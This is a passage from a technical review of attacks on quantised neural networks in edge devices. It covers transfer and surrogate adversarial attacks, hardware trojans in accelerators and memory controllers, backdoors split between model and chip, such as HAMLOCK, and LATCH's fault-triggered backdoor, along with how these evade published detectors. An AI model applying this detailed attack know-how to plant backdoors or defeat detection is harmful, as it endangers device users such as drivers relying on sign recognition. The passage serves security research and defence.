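| 32-bit ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 89.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| 2-bit ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 91.9% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| 32-bit ResNet-20, patch | ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 87.2% | 83.7% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 32-bit Inception-v3, patch | Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 89.1% | 60.1% | 55.3% | 50.7% |

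In Yang and colleagues' experiment, lowering the target's precision from 32 to 8 bits reduced the success rate of attacks prepared on full-precision surrogates by at most 1.4 percentage points. The reductions were larger at lower precisions, as the 2019 work would predict. But an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can prepare the attack on a 2-bit surrogate. Against ResNet-18, a 2-bit ResNet-34 surrogate was more effective than a full-precision one at every target precision. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ResNet-34 as the target, the 2-bit surrogate was slightly less effective against 32-bit and 8-bit targets but more effective at all lower precisions.

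The patch results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, 8-bit conversion reduced the attack's success rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points across five networks. Guesmi and colleagues suggest that the reduction was small because a patch produces strong activations in one part of the image. These activations remained visible in the feature maps even at 2 bits. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell by 29 points against Inception-v3 and by about as much against Swin-S, a vision transformer, from 91.8% to 62.1%. The researchers had trained Inception-v3 for low precision but converted Swin-S only after training, so the training method alone is unlikely to explain the drop. They describe quantised networks as highly susceptible, and a 60% success rate supports that, although a 29-point drop is still substantial.

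Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, tested an attacker who starts without a copy of the model but has temporary access to the device, feeds images in through the camera connection and sees only the predicted class. The researchers sent 50,000 images from the original training set and used the predicted classes to train a surrogate model. Its architecture could differ from the target's, and it agreed with the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model on about 83% of images. They then used the surrogate to prepare perturbations of up to 8/255 and tried them on 1,000 test images.

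| Task | Target | Clean accuracy | After one gradient step | After repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detection | 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detection | Full precision | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

The two versions of each model were almost equally vulnerable. The attack was weaker on person detection, where the surrogates reached only about 70–72% accuracy. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that the target's yes-or-no answers gave the surrogates less information, and that an image must change more to cross the single boundary between two classes.

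Collecting the model's answers to 50,000 images takes only 28 minutes at the camera's maximum of 30 frames a second. This agrees with the half hour that Huckelberry and colleagues calculate for the fastest of three microcontroller boards. The slowest would need 3.4 hours. Assuming that the attacker has the target's own training images is generous to the attacker, although someone attacking a doorbell could use public pictures of people instead.

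The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues worked about as well on full-precision models as on quantised ones, so their results don't support their further claim that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. They base the claim on rival attacks that did much better at full precision than at 8 bits, but they copied those figures from Costa and Pinto. The two studies' models differed in clean accuracy, and their perturbations differed in size. One version of the Square Attack could change values by at most 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the new attack. A simpler explanation is that the surrogate has no rounding steps, so quantisation never interferes with the search.

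The studies disagree partly because they used different sizes of perturbation. DeepFool's changes in Costa and Pinto's tests were often too small to survive rounding, while Yang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 pixel levels. The choice of surrogate also affects the comparison with the full-precision model. If the surrogate is the full-precision version of the target, the attack fits that version exactly, so almost any change to the model looks like a gain in robustness. The surrogates in *Breaking TinyML* were imitations, so the attack fit neither version exactly, and the 8-bit model's advantage disappeared.

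Differences between gradients were a poor guide to transfer. Costa and Pinto compared gradient directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They measured 0.00 between the floating-point CIFAR-10 model and both of its quantised versions, yet AutoAttack transferred to both almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.12 between their surrogates and a range of targets. Even this low value reflects a lot of shared structure, because two random directions in an image with hundreds of thousands of values would typically have a similarity of about 0.002.

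### Defences that survive conversion to integers

Costa and Pinto also tested six defences, four of which change how the model is trained. The most effective were two forms of adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial inputs during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. An exact gradient isn't available for this type of integer model, so the researchers trained the floating-point version and then converted it.

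Standard adversarial training with projected gradient descent raised the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images from 9.8% to 73.2%. The floating-point version was 69.3% accurate after the same training. The benefit survives conversion to 8-bit because the training moves the decision boundary away from ordinary images. The average distance to the boundary, measured with DeepFool, rose from 0.08 to 0.42. Conversion changes each weight by at most about half a quantization step, which shifts the boundary much less than that. The defence also adds no work during inference, so it suits microcontrollers.

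One apparent contradiction is that the hardened 8-bit model had 43.4% accuracy on DeepFool images, while the undefended 8-bit model had 78.4%. But DeepFool had to make much larger changes to fool the hardened floating-point model, typically about 1.9 pixel levels per value instead of 0.4. Rounding removed many of the smaller changes but could not remove the larger ones.

Adversarial training lowered the 8-bit models' clean accuracy from 87.5% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10, from 91.0% to 78.5% on person detection and from 97.0% to 96.0% on coffee plants. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can make larger changes to the input. The stronger of the two Carlini-Wagner attacks still reduced the adversarially trained 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 18.0%, although its total change to the input was two and a half times as large as before the training. With perturbations of 16/255, the strongest attack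 that Yang and colleagues tested fooled five adversarially trained full-precision models 87.1% of the time on average.

The other two training methods were less reliable. Defensive distillation trains a second model on the probabilities produced by the first, which makes the second model's answers less sensitive to changes in the input. The distilled 8-bit CIFAR-10 model was 65.7% accurate on transferred AutoAttack images but only 5.0% accurate on Carlini-Wagner images, which suggests that the defence had mostly masked the gradient. Ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial inputs from other models, gave only 8.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, even though its designers intended it to resist transferred attacks.

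The remaining defences clean the image before the model receives it. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the picture, then flags the image as suspicious if the model's output changes too much. Pixel Defend uses a second neural network to rebuild the image to resemble the training data. Costa and Pinto found that these methods worked very well against small perturbations but not against larger ones. Smoothing away differences of 2 brightness levels barely changes the picture, but a perturbation of 20 levels can be as strong as a faint edge, and a filter that removed it would remove the edge too.

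Those results also overstate how well the filters work, because Costa and Pinto used images prepared against the undefended models. An attacker who knew about the filter could account for it when searching for adversarial images. Pixel Defend is too large for many devices because its network grows with the size of the image, and Costa and Pinto could run it only on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images. Microcontrollers with a floating-point unit or a signal processor are better suited to this kind of filtering.

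### What a manufacturer can claim

A manufacturer can reasonably claim that very faint perturbations often fail against an 8-bit model and that some attacks on the device itself will struggle to find adversarial inputs, but neither shows that the model is robust. A fair test would include adversarial images prepared on the floating-point version and on a separately trained surrogate, with perturbations of several pixel levels. The limited range of 8-bit weights reduces the damage from random hardware faults but doesn't protect against altered images.

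Lower-precision models better resist attacks prepared at full precision, particularly if the attacker uses the same architecture. In the clearest case, ResNet-34, the success rate fell from 100% at 32 bits to 99.2% at 8 bits and 78.8% at 5 bits. But attackers can adapt to quantisation, as Yang and colleagues' Quantization Aware Attack does. It trains a 2-bit surrogate for one further pass through the data, alternating between quantised and full-precision activations. It alternates in the same way while preparing the perturbation, so the perturbation has to work at both precisions. This raised the average success rate of a standard attack from 81.9% to 93.7% against nine ImageNet models of other architectures, at 2 to 8 bits.

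On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of 8/255, the same method raised the attack success rate against a 1-bit AlexNet from 47.0% to 73.9%. Its success rate against the 8-bit AlexNet was 81.6%, so the 1-bit version was still slightly harder to fool. The order was reversed for another network, NIN, where the attack fooled the 1-bit version 74.0% of the time and the 8-bit version only 53.1%. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't determine which version is safer, and a manufacturer would have to test each low-precision model against an adapted attack.

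## Trojans that wait for a particular input

An attacker can build a trojan into an accelerator and trigger it much later by showing the camera a printed pattern. The attacker needs access to the circuit only once, before the device goes into use, and afterwards needs no more access than a passer-by on the street. The attacker can also choose which image the trojan spoils, whereas a counter like FINN-Tro's spoils whichever image comes next.

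It is hard to recognise the pattern with a circuit small enough to hide, because an accelerator receives an image in fragments. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, calculate that a typical memory request delivers 64 bytes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 150,528 bytes, so it arrives in 2,352 fragments, mixed with other data. In simulations of four common networks, the image made up less than 1% of the data the accelerator read from memory. The camera also adds noise, and software may crop, resize or rotate the image before it reaches the accelerator.

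Under these conditions, a circuit that checks for exact pixel values will often miss the pattern. Amgain and colleagues cite an earlier design that compares nine 8-bit values from a 3 × 3 window with a stored pattern. If noise leaves each value unchanged half the time, all nine match in only one picture out of 512. A circuit that could recognise objects despite the noise would be too large to hide, so researchers have moved the recognition to other parts of the system.

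### Matching the activations of one chosen image

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao place the trigger between two layers of the network. They assume the chip has the model's weights wired into it, so an attacker in the supply chain can read the whole model from the design. The attacker doesn't have the training or test data.

The attacker chooses one image, runs it through a copy of the network and records the activations entering one layer. The trigger circuit fires when that layer's incoming activations closely resemble this record. The attacker then works out which of the layer's outputs to change so that the remaining layers give a wrong answer. The same kind of search produces adversarial inputs, but here it starts in the middle of the network. Clements and Lao adapted a method that changes as few values as possible, because every changed neuron needs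 extra circuitry.

They tested the attack in software on seven-layer networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the fifth layer of the MNIST network, which has 5,880 neurons, causing any wrong answer required changing an average of 0.03% of the neurons, or about two. Forcing a particular wrong answer required changing 0.39%, or about 23. The paper's abstract gives 0.03% as the figure for forcing a particular wrong answer, but the detailed results show that it is for causing any wrong answer. The changes worked for at least 95% of the trigger images in every layer tested and did not alter the answers to any of the ordinary test images.

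Clements and Lao only sketched the circuits, so the size of the trigger is unknown. The trigger would have to compare many activations at once, and the number of altered neurons doesn't include the circuitry for that. It is also tied to one image. An attacker who can send the device a stored file can reproduce that image exactly, but a camera's pictures of the same scene always differ slightly. A looser comparison would tolerate more variation but might also set off the Trojan on ordinary images.

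### Recognising a pattern in memory traffic

In Hu and colleagues' attack, the attacker supplies only the memory controller, the circuit that manages traffic between the accelerator and its external memory. The attacker knows nothing about the model and does not control the toolchain, so the trojan must find the image in the traffic before it can check for a pattern.

The Trojan detects the start of a new inference by counting reads and writes. The last layer of an image classifier is usually fully connected, meaning that every neuron in it has a weight for every input, so the accelerator reads many weights but writes few results. The first layer of the next inference has few weights to read and a large feature map to write. The ratio of reads to writes therefore drops sharply when a new image arrives. Hu and colleagues treat a drop by a factor of more than 2,000 as the start of a new inference.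 Between most other layers, the ratio changes by at most a factor of two. The method worked in simulations of three accelerator designs running several families of networks.

The trigger is a fractal, a figure made of smaller copies of itself, such as a triangle divided into smaller and smaller triangles. The circuit treats each 64-byte fragment as a square of 8 × 8 pixels and converts it to black and white. The first fragment with roughly the right share of black pixels becomes the reference. When a later fragment has a similar share, the circuit compares it with the reference and counts it as a match if more than 57 of the 64 pixels agree. Enough matches activate the trojan. Fragments of a natural scene rarely resemble each other this closely, and a fractal keeps its repeated structure when resized or cropped.

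A 900 × 900 pixel fractal set off the trigger about 95% of the time after being resized to 300 × 300 and cropped to 256 × 256. A harsher combination of cropping, blurring and rotation by up to 40 degrees lowered the rate to 91%. The simplest version of the trigger also fired on about 0.02% of the 1.28 million ordinary ImageNet photographs, or roughly 256 of them. Requiring matches for two different shares of black removed all these false alarms, but a test of that size can't rule out a rate of one in 430,000. On a camera that processes 30 varied images a second, that would be about one false alarm every four hours.

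Once triggered, the payload stays active for a set period, so the attacker can show the fractal first and then the scene they want the model to misread. In one version, the trojan sets randomly chosen values in the feature maps to zero as the accelerator writes them to memory. Zeroing 30% of the values in the convolution layers reduced ResNet-34's accuracy by 95% relative to its original level.

A second version produces a chosen wrong answer by inserting an adversarial patch into the image data. Storing a whole replacement image would take about 40 times the area of the finished trojan, so the circuit stores a patch of only 16 × 16 pixels. A patch that small succeeded less than 2% of the time by itself, so the trojan also blanks out a large block of the image around it. This raised the success rate to more than 80% on the four networks that Hu and colleagues used to prepare the patches and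 more than 60% on four others.

The trojan that inserts patches takes up 0.24% of the memory controller. Hu and colleagues also put it at 0.00065% of the whole accelerator, but that figure is for a data-centre chip of 331 square millimetres, so the share would be larger on a typical edge chip. They simulated the effects of the attack in software and did not build a chip. The method depends on traffic to external memory, so it would not work on a microcontroller that keeps the image and weights on the chip.

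### Using a neuron as the detector

A neural network is already good at recognising patterns, so an attacker can use it to do most of the trigger detection and have the Trojan circuit monitor the result. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies this idea to networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses instead of numbers. A special input makes one chosen neuron produce an unusual series of pulses. An altered circuit in that neuron then saturates it, so it keeps firing and disrupts the rest of the network.

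The next two designs use a model backdoor to recognise the pattern. In one, the circuit replaces a few weights so that the model both detects the pattern and gives the wrong answer. In the other, the model only detects the pattern, and the circuit changes the answer.

### A trojan that receives its backdoor later

A manufacturer may finish an accelerator before the model it will run exists. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes a programmable trojan for this case. Before or during manufacture, the attacker adds a circuit that can replace selected weights but does not yet hold the new values. After the sale, someone extracts the model from a device, calculates a backdoor for it and loads the new weights into the trojan. In a car, this could happen during a routine inspection or through remote access. A manufacturer could put the circuit in every car but load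 the backdoor into only a few.

The chip has little room for extra weights, so the backdoor has to change as few of them as possible. Warnecke and colleagues write the problem as

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to f(x; θ + δ) = s and f(x + T; θ + δ) = t

Here θ is the original set of weights, δ is the set of changes to them, and ‖δ‖₀ is the number of weights that change. The function f gives the model's answer to an image x of a stop sign, and T is the trigger pattern. The altered model must give the correct class s for the plain sign and the attacker's class t for the sign with the pattern.

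An exact solution is impractical, so Warnecke and colleagues retrain only the last layer and add a penalty for changing it. They also design the pattern to activate a single neuron strongly, which concentrates the changes in that neuron's connections. Retraining needs images but not the original training data. They used 30 photographs of stop signs they had taken in their own city.

They compared several penalties, including L0, which depends on how many weights change, and L1, which depends on the total size of the changes. If adding 8 to one weight would plant the same backdoor as adding 1 to each of five weights, the L0 penalty is lower for the single large change, while the L1 penalty is lower for the five small ones, which total only 5.

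### Why the smallest backdoor grows after quantisation

The single large change loses its apparent advantage when the model is quantised, because it can alter almost every stored integer in the group. In the earlier example of 8-bit storage, the largest weight in a group was 1.27, so the scale was 0.01 and a weight of 0.734 was stored as 73. If a backdoor raises one weight in that group to 5.08, the scale rises to 5.08 ÷ 127 = 0.04, and the unchanged weight of 0.734 is stored as 18. A trojan that replaced only the integer for the raised weight would give the accelerator a mixture of weights stored at two different scales.

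The table shows how many weights a backdoor had to change to reach a 90% success rate, measured before quantisation. The network was a version of VGG-16 that classified road signs in 200 × 200 pixel images. The baseline is an earlier method without either penalty.

| Size of pattern | Baseline | L0 penalty, before quantisation | L0 penalty, after | L1 penalty, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
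| 20 × 20 | 1,339 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 |
| 30 × 30 | 1,092 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 |
| 40 × 40 | 87 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 |
| 50 × 50 | 60 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 |

The last layer connects 1,024 neurons to 43 classes, so it has 44,032 weights. The L0 backdoor therefore changed nearly the whole layer after quantisation, however few weights it had changed before. The L1 backdoor avoided this because its changes were too small to alter the quantisation scale.

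Larger patterns needed fewer changes because they activated the chosen neuron more strongly, but they are also easier for people to notice. The number of changes also depended on the type of network. With a 30 × 30 pattern, the L1 method needed 499 to 654 changes on three other road-sign networks. On a face-recognition network with more than 10 million weights in its last layer, it needed only five, with a pattern covering about 7% of the image.

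### The test on a commercial accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues inserted their trojan into the accelerator design that Xilinx supplies with its Vitis AI software. The design is a commercial IP core for FPGAs. Its description is encrypted, but they cite published attacks on the encryption standard. They put the trojan in the load unit, which copies weights from shared memory into the accelerator's internal buffer.

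Each load instruction specifies a starting address and fetches a series of 16-byte lines. The trojan compares the address with a stored list. If the address matches an entry, a register marks which lines to replace, and a switch sends the attacker's version of them to the buffer. The accelerator then computes correctly with the altered weights. The model in shared memory never changes, so a cryptographic check of that copy still passes.

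The pattern used on the board was 50 × 50 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and made the model classify "stop" signs as "right of way". Before quantisation, changing seven weights was enough for 90% success. After quantisation there were still seven changes, but they had less effect. Adding more changes raised the success rate until it levelled off at about 83% with 40. Warnecke and colleagues chose 30, which gave 78.15%, so the model still classified more than one in five marked stop signs correctly.

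The backdoor hardly changed accuracy on ordinary inputs. Quantisation had already reduced accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, and the backdoored versions stayed at around 94%. With 30 replacements, the trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles. The paper also says that the 30 weights are 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this appears to refer to the last layer, since it matches 30 out of the 43,739 parameters in the table. VGG-16 has millions of weights, so 30 is a far smaller share of the whole network.

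Warnecke and colleagues did not demonstrate loading the new weights onto a chip with a fixed circuit. They loaded them by updating the FPGA's configuration, which isn't possible on such a chip. The attacker would instead have to build in a hidden way to program the trojan, and the reported overhead doesn't include one. Regaining access to the device after it is sold may also be difficult.

### HAMLOCK: the model gives a signal and the circuit changes the answer

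In HAMLOCK, Amgain and colleagues divide the backdoor between the model and the hardware differently. They alter at most three neurons to produce unusually high activations when the pattern is in the image. One small circuit checks those neurons, and another raises the logit of the attacker's class. They found that an ordinary model backdoor doesn't provide a usable signal, because it spreads its response over many neurons, and no single neuron clearly separates images with the pattern from images without it.

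The single-neuron version uses a neuron in the first layer, where the weights multiply pixel values directly. The attacker sets all the neuron's weights to zero except those for the pixels under the pattern, a 3 × 3 square. The attacker then adjusts either the pattern or the remaining weights so that they fit each other as closely as possible.

Suppose the neuron covers only three pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and has weights of (2, −1, 3). The pattern (1, 0, 1) excites it most, giving 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. A bias of −4.5 reduces the output to 0.5. A plain grey patch of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, which the neuron replaces with zero. The circuit only has to check whether the output is positive.

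The three-neuron version spreads the alteration over three randomly chosen layers, in case someone examines the first layer closely. The attacker uses 100 clean images to find neurons the model can do without, then picks those that already respond most to the pattern and adjusts their weights to strengthen the response. The trojan fires only if all three neurons pass their thresholds. If each neuron independently passed its threshold for 1% of clean images, all three would pass for one clean image in a million.

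These tests need very little logic because each can use only part of a 32-bit floating-point number, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the remaining digits. The single-neuron circuit can read just the sign bit. The three-neuron circuit compares the exponents, which show the approximate size of each activation, and ignores the remaining digits.

The payload also works on the exponent. Adding 1 to the exponent doubles the number, so in the small classifier it would raise the "go" score from 12 to 24, above the 18 for "stop". The same operation would make a negative logit more negative, so a practical circuit would also have to handle the sign.

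Amgain and colleagues tested HAMLOCK on seven combinations of network and data set. The single-neuron version succeeded 100% of the time on the altered hardware. On ordinary hardware, the same models put at most 0.6% of marked images in the attacker's class. The table shows how much each version reduced clean accuracy, in percentage points. GTSRB is a set of German road-sign images.

| Data set and network | One neuron, adjusted pattern | One neuron, adjusted weights | Three neurons | Success with three neurons |
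|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 100% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 96.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 93.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 97.0% |

Adjusting the pattern usually reduces accuracy less because it leaves more of the original model intact. Most of the accuracy losses on ImageNet are large enough for an owner to notice.

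The attacker can also make the trigger more selective. In another test, the trojan required two marks in different corners of the image. It always activated when both marks were present and never when only one was. Adding a counter could keep the trojan dormant for months.

### Why inspecting the model finds no complete backdoor

HAMLOCK puts only the first step from the trigger pattern to the wrong answer in the model file. A conventional backdoor puts every step there, so an inspector who has the file can search for a small pattern that pushes many different images into one class, without knowing anything about the attacker.

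Suppose the small classifier has an extra neuron that outputs 9 when a mark is present and 0 otherwise, and that both classes give this neuron a weight of zero. The scores are 18 for "stop" and 12 for "go" with or without the mark, so an inspector could try every possible mark on the model and always get "stop". When the neuron outputs 9, however, the altered circuit doubles the "go" score to 24, and the answer becomes "go" through a connection that exists only on the chip.

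The trojan in *Evil from Within* leaves even less to find, because the owner's file is exactly the one the developer trained. HAMLOCK leaves an unusual neuron in the file. In the single-neuron version, that neuron's weights are zero everywhere except in one small square, and Amgain and colleagues concede that a dedicated inspector might notice it. But a neuron that responds strongly to one pattern isn't proof of an attack, since ordinary networks contain specialised neurons too.

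Retraining doesn't remove the signal either. It fixes a conventional backdoor by showing the model marked images with their right labels, but HAMLOCK's model already classifies those images correctly, so there is no error to fix. The single-neuron version of the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after several kinds of retraining and after pruning, which removes neurons that seem to contribute little. The three-neuron version stayed at about 90% or higher.

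Amgain and colleagues also ran published backdoor detectors on the altered models. Two that inspect a whole model, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found no backdoors. But they also missed every example of DFBA, an existing attack that puts the complete backdoor in the weights, so this test can't show that dividing the backdoor made it harder to detect.

Two other detectors, IBD-PSC and TED, give clearer evidence. They examine individual images with access to the model's internal values, and they caught between 81% and 100% of DFBA's marked images but did no better than guessing on HAMLOCK's. The researchers ran these tests without the trojan, when the marked images get correct answers, so the result confirms the reasoning above. It doesn't show how well the same detectors would work if they could read the altered chip's activations and answers.

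They tested the complete system only with STRIP and BBCaL, detectors that use its inputs and outputs. Both detectors also performed close to chance, but they did about as badly on DFBA.

### Which HAMLOCK claims still need testing

All the HAMLOCK models used 32-bit floating-point numbers, while many edge accelerators use 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. Comparing an 8-bit activation with a threshold would take just as little hardware, so the attack could probably be adapted. But an activation far above the others is hard to represent in 8 bits. If the scale stretches to include it, the other activations lose precision. If the scale stays the same, the accelerator clamps the activation to the highest value, which ordinary images may also reach. Nobody has yet shown how much of the attack's 100% success rate would remain with 8-bit integers.

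The hardware figures are estimates from synthesis, in which software converts a circuit description into logic gates and calculates their area and power. The researchers did not manufacture a chip. The trojan's estimated area was 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, at most 0.10% of any of the accelerators. The abstract reports area and power overheads as low as 0.01%, but the power overhead reached 3.39% for the three-neuron trojan on the VGG-16 accelerator. That accelerator is by far the smallest of the three and uses only 0.7 milliwatts. The trojan is the same size on every accelerator, so it is proportionally larger on the small, efficient designs that edge products need.

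The abstract also calls the trojan undetectable, but Amgain and colleagues ran no tests designed to find altered hardware. They argue that ordinary test inputs would almost never trigger it and that its power use would disappear among normal differences between chips. Both arguments are plausible for a tester who knows nothing about the attack. But a tester who has the altered model could calculate an input that strongly excites each neuron and compare the chip's answers with those of a software copy.

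### What each attack requires

The designs require different things of the attacker. A foothold here means a separate point where the attacker has to interfere with the product.

| Design | Knowledge of the model | Footholds | After a model update | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | All weights | The circuit | Needs a new trojan, because the weights are part of the chip | Not measured |
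| Hu and colleagues | None | The memory controller | Keeps working if the memory traffic keeps its usual form | 0.09% of the memory controller, or 0.24% with the patch |
| Warnecke and colleagues | All weights, obtained after the sale | The circuit, then a device in use | The attacker can load a new backdoor | 0.24% of the accelerator |
| HAMLOCK | All weights and a few clean images | The model and the circuit | Survives retraining, but a replacement model needs the same alteration | Up to 0.10% of the accelerator |

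The sizes are not directly comparable, because the 0.24% from Warnecke and colleagues refers to logic on an FPGA, while Hu and colleagues and HAMLOCK give estimates of silicon area. HAMLOCK requires access to both the model and the chip, but in practice this may be a single requirement, because a manufacturer that loads the model onto the chip controls both.

A backdoor can survive a small model update. Warnecke and colleagues retrained three models for 20 further passes through new data and found that backdoors prepared for the old weights still had a high success rate. A completely new model is harder for the attacker to deal with. The manufacturer in HAMLOCK could alter the new model in the same way and use the compiler to assign the signalling neurons to the part of the chip that contains the trojan. An attacker who doesn't control the toolchain would do better with the memory trojan,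 which doesn't depend on particular weights.

None of these four experiments tested a printed pattern in front of a camera connected to an altered chip. Hu and colleagues came closest, testing the fractal with simulated noise, rotation and cropping. HAMLOCK's pattern occupies nine pixels, about 0.02% of an ImageNet picture, and the single-neuron version depends on a few pixels at a fixed position. A sticker seen from a moving car would rarely line up with those pixels. A device that interferes with the camera cable, like the one Oyama and colleagues used to draw a mark in the corner of every frame, would deliver such a pattern much more reliably.

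## Other ways in which hardware and input attacks combine

Attackers can also combine hardware and input attacks without a trojan in the chip. They can use an injected fault to trigger a model backdoor, or exploit defects in the chip that make its model easier to fool. Power measurements can help an attacker copy a model and use the copy to prepare adversarial inputs. An attacker can choose inputs that leave the model's output unchanged but slow the device down or drain its battery.

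### LATCH: a fault that triggers a model backdoor

Hommes and colleagues built a backdoor attack, called LATCH, that is triggered by an injected fault instead of the usual trigger, a pattern in the image. Someone tampers with the model before it reaches the device. The model behaves normally until an attacker near the device disturbs the chip at the right moment. This changes one byte inside the network, and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer whatever the image shows.

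Suppose the small classifier had a fifth activation that was 0 for every image, with a weight of 1 for "go" and 0 for "stop". The scores would still be 18 for "stop" and 12 for "go". A fault that changed this activation to 127, the highest signed 8-bit value, would raise "go" to 139. An inspector could try every possible image without finding the backdoor, because no image changes the fifth activation.

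The attacker first has to learn which changes a fault can reliably cause. On a copy of the target board, the attacker varies the timing and strength of the disturbance until it repeatedly changes the same byte to the same value, then builds the backdoor around that value. One useful fault hit an instruction that multiplies two pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. It set one value in a feature map to 127 and changed nothing else.

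Hommes and colleagues planted the backdoor in two ways. In the first, they overwrote the chosen value in 10% of the training examples and labelled those examples as class 7. In the second, they edited the finished 8-bit weights by hand, without training data. They connected the chosen byte through 16 channels of the next layer to the output, where it raised the score for class 7 and lowered the other scores. The hand-edited digit classifier was 97.4% accurate on ordinary images, about two percentage points below the versions trained with the backdoor.

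The tests used ARM Cortex-M4 microcontrollers running 8-bit networks. The table shows how often a single attempt produced the intended fault.

| Location of the fault | Data set | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, while the chip copies the image | MNIST | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolution layer | MNIST | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second convolution layer | MNIST | 17.8% | 100% |
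| One multiply-and-add instruction in the second layer | MNIST | 13.0% | Not reported |
| Second convolution layer | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 100% |

The backdoor worked every time the intended fault occurred. An attacker who can retry doesn't need a high success rate for each pulse. At 13%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%, close to the observed 76%. At 5.8%, it would take 39 attempts to reach a 90% chance. An attacker might have time for that at a face-recognition lock, but not when targeting a passing car. Some failed attempts also reset the chip, which the owner might notice.

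The near-perfect voltage results came from a research board clocked at 7.37 MHz, while the board in the pulse experiments ran at 32 MHz. As in the earlier microcontroller experiments, the researchers also added timing signals to the code, which an unmodified product would lack. The do-nothing instructions that they inserted between reading and storing the pixel appear to have made the pulse attack easier, because the faulty value came from those instructions.

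LATCH requires both a compromised model and physical access to the device. The one-byte fault has no noticeable effect on a clean model's accuracy, and the compromised model gives normal answers if the attacker can't get near the device. The backdoor also depends on the software that runs the model, so a new compiler version or firmware update could move the critical moment or change the faulty value.

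### Which defences detect LATCH

Hommes and colleagues tried four published backdoor detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for a small image change that pushes every image into one class. ABS stimulates individual neurons, and Activation Clustering looks for suspicious groups among the model's internal values. STRIP blends an incoming image with several clean ones and flags it as carrying a trigger if the model's answer stays the same.

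On MNIST, all four detection methods found the backdoor triggered by a pixel, three found the one triggered by a fault in the first layer, and only Activation Clustering found the one triggered by a fault in the second layer. On CIFAR-10, three methods found the pixel backdoor, one found the first-layer backdoor, and none found the second-layer backdoor. A pixel backdoor is easier to find because an altered image can trigger it without any fault. Altering the image can also imitate some first-layer faults, but faults in deeper layers are harder to imitate.

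The researchers then adapted STRIP by injecting the fault while it examined each image. The adapted test detected the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected about 100% of ordinary images, probably because the fault forces class 7 on every blended image, so every incoming image looks as if it carries a trigger. The test could help a laboratory decide whether a model has a backdoor if the laboratory knows which fault to inject, but it can't screen images on a working device.

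Protecting the code with randomised self-reduction gave better results. This method repeats a calculation with different random numbers and compares the answers. To copy a pixel value x, the processor calculates (x + r) − r twice, with a different random r each time. It stores the value only if the two results agree, then reads the stored copy back to check it. In 500 attempts with a single pulse, no fault succeeded, compared with about 170 expected at the earlier success rate of 34.3%. The check raised an alarm in 21.4% of attempts.

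The protection adds more overhead for the multiply-and-add instruction, which would take ten instructions instead of one. Since these operations make up most of inference, the whole model would run roughly ten times slower. An attacker can also defeat the comparison with two well-timed faults. For the pixel copy, the two pulses had to arrive within 400 nanoseconds of each other. The researchers' equipment needed at least 800 nanoseconds to recover between pulses, but they note that another commercial pulse generator needs only 10.

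### Defects that make a small input change enough

A hardware fault can weaken a model without changing its answers to ordinary images. Suppose a fault changes the fourth "stop" weight in the small classifier from 1 to 0. For the input (6, 4, 3, 5), the "stop" score falls from 18 to 13, which is still above the "go" score of 12, so a test with this input would not reveal the fault. The attacker then changes each input value by the same amount, lowering the first and fourth and raising the second and third.

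| Change to each value | Intact classifier: stop, go | Faulty classifier: stop, go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18, 12 | 13, 12 |
| 0.5 | 16.5, 13.5 | 12, 13.5 |
| 1 | 15, 15 | 11, 15 |

Neither an input change of 0.5 nor the fault alone changes the classifier's output, but together they change it to "go". Fooling the intact classifier takes a change of more than 1, while fooling the faulty one takes only slightly more than 0.2. The fault helps the attack by removing most of the lead, even though it makes the classifier less sensitive to the input, with each unit of change now lowering the lead by 5 instead of 6.

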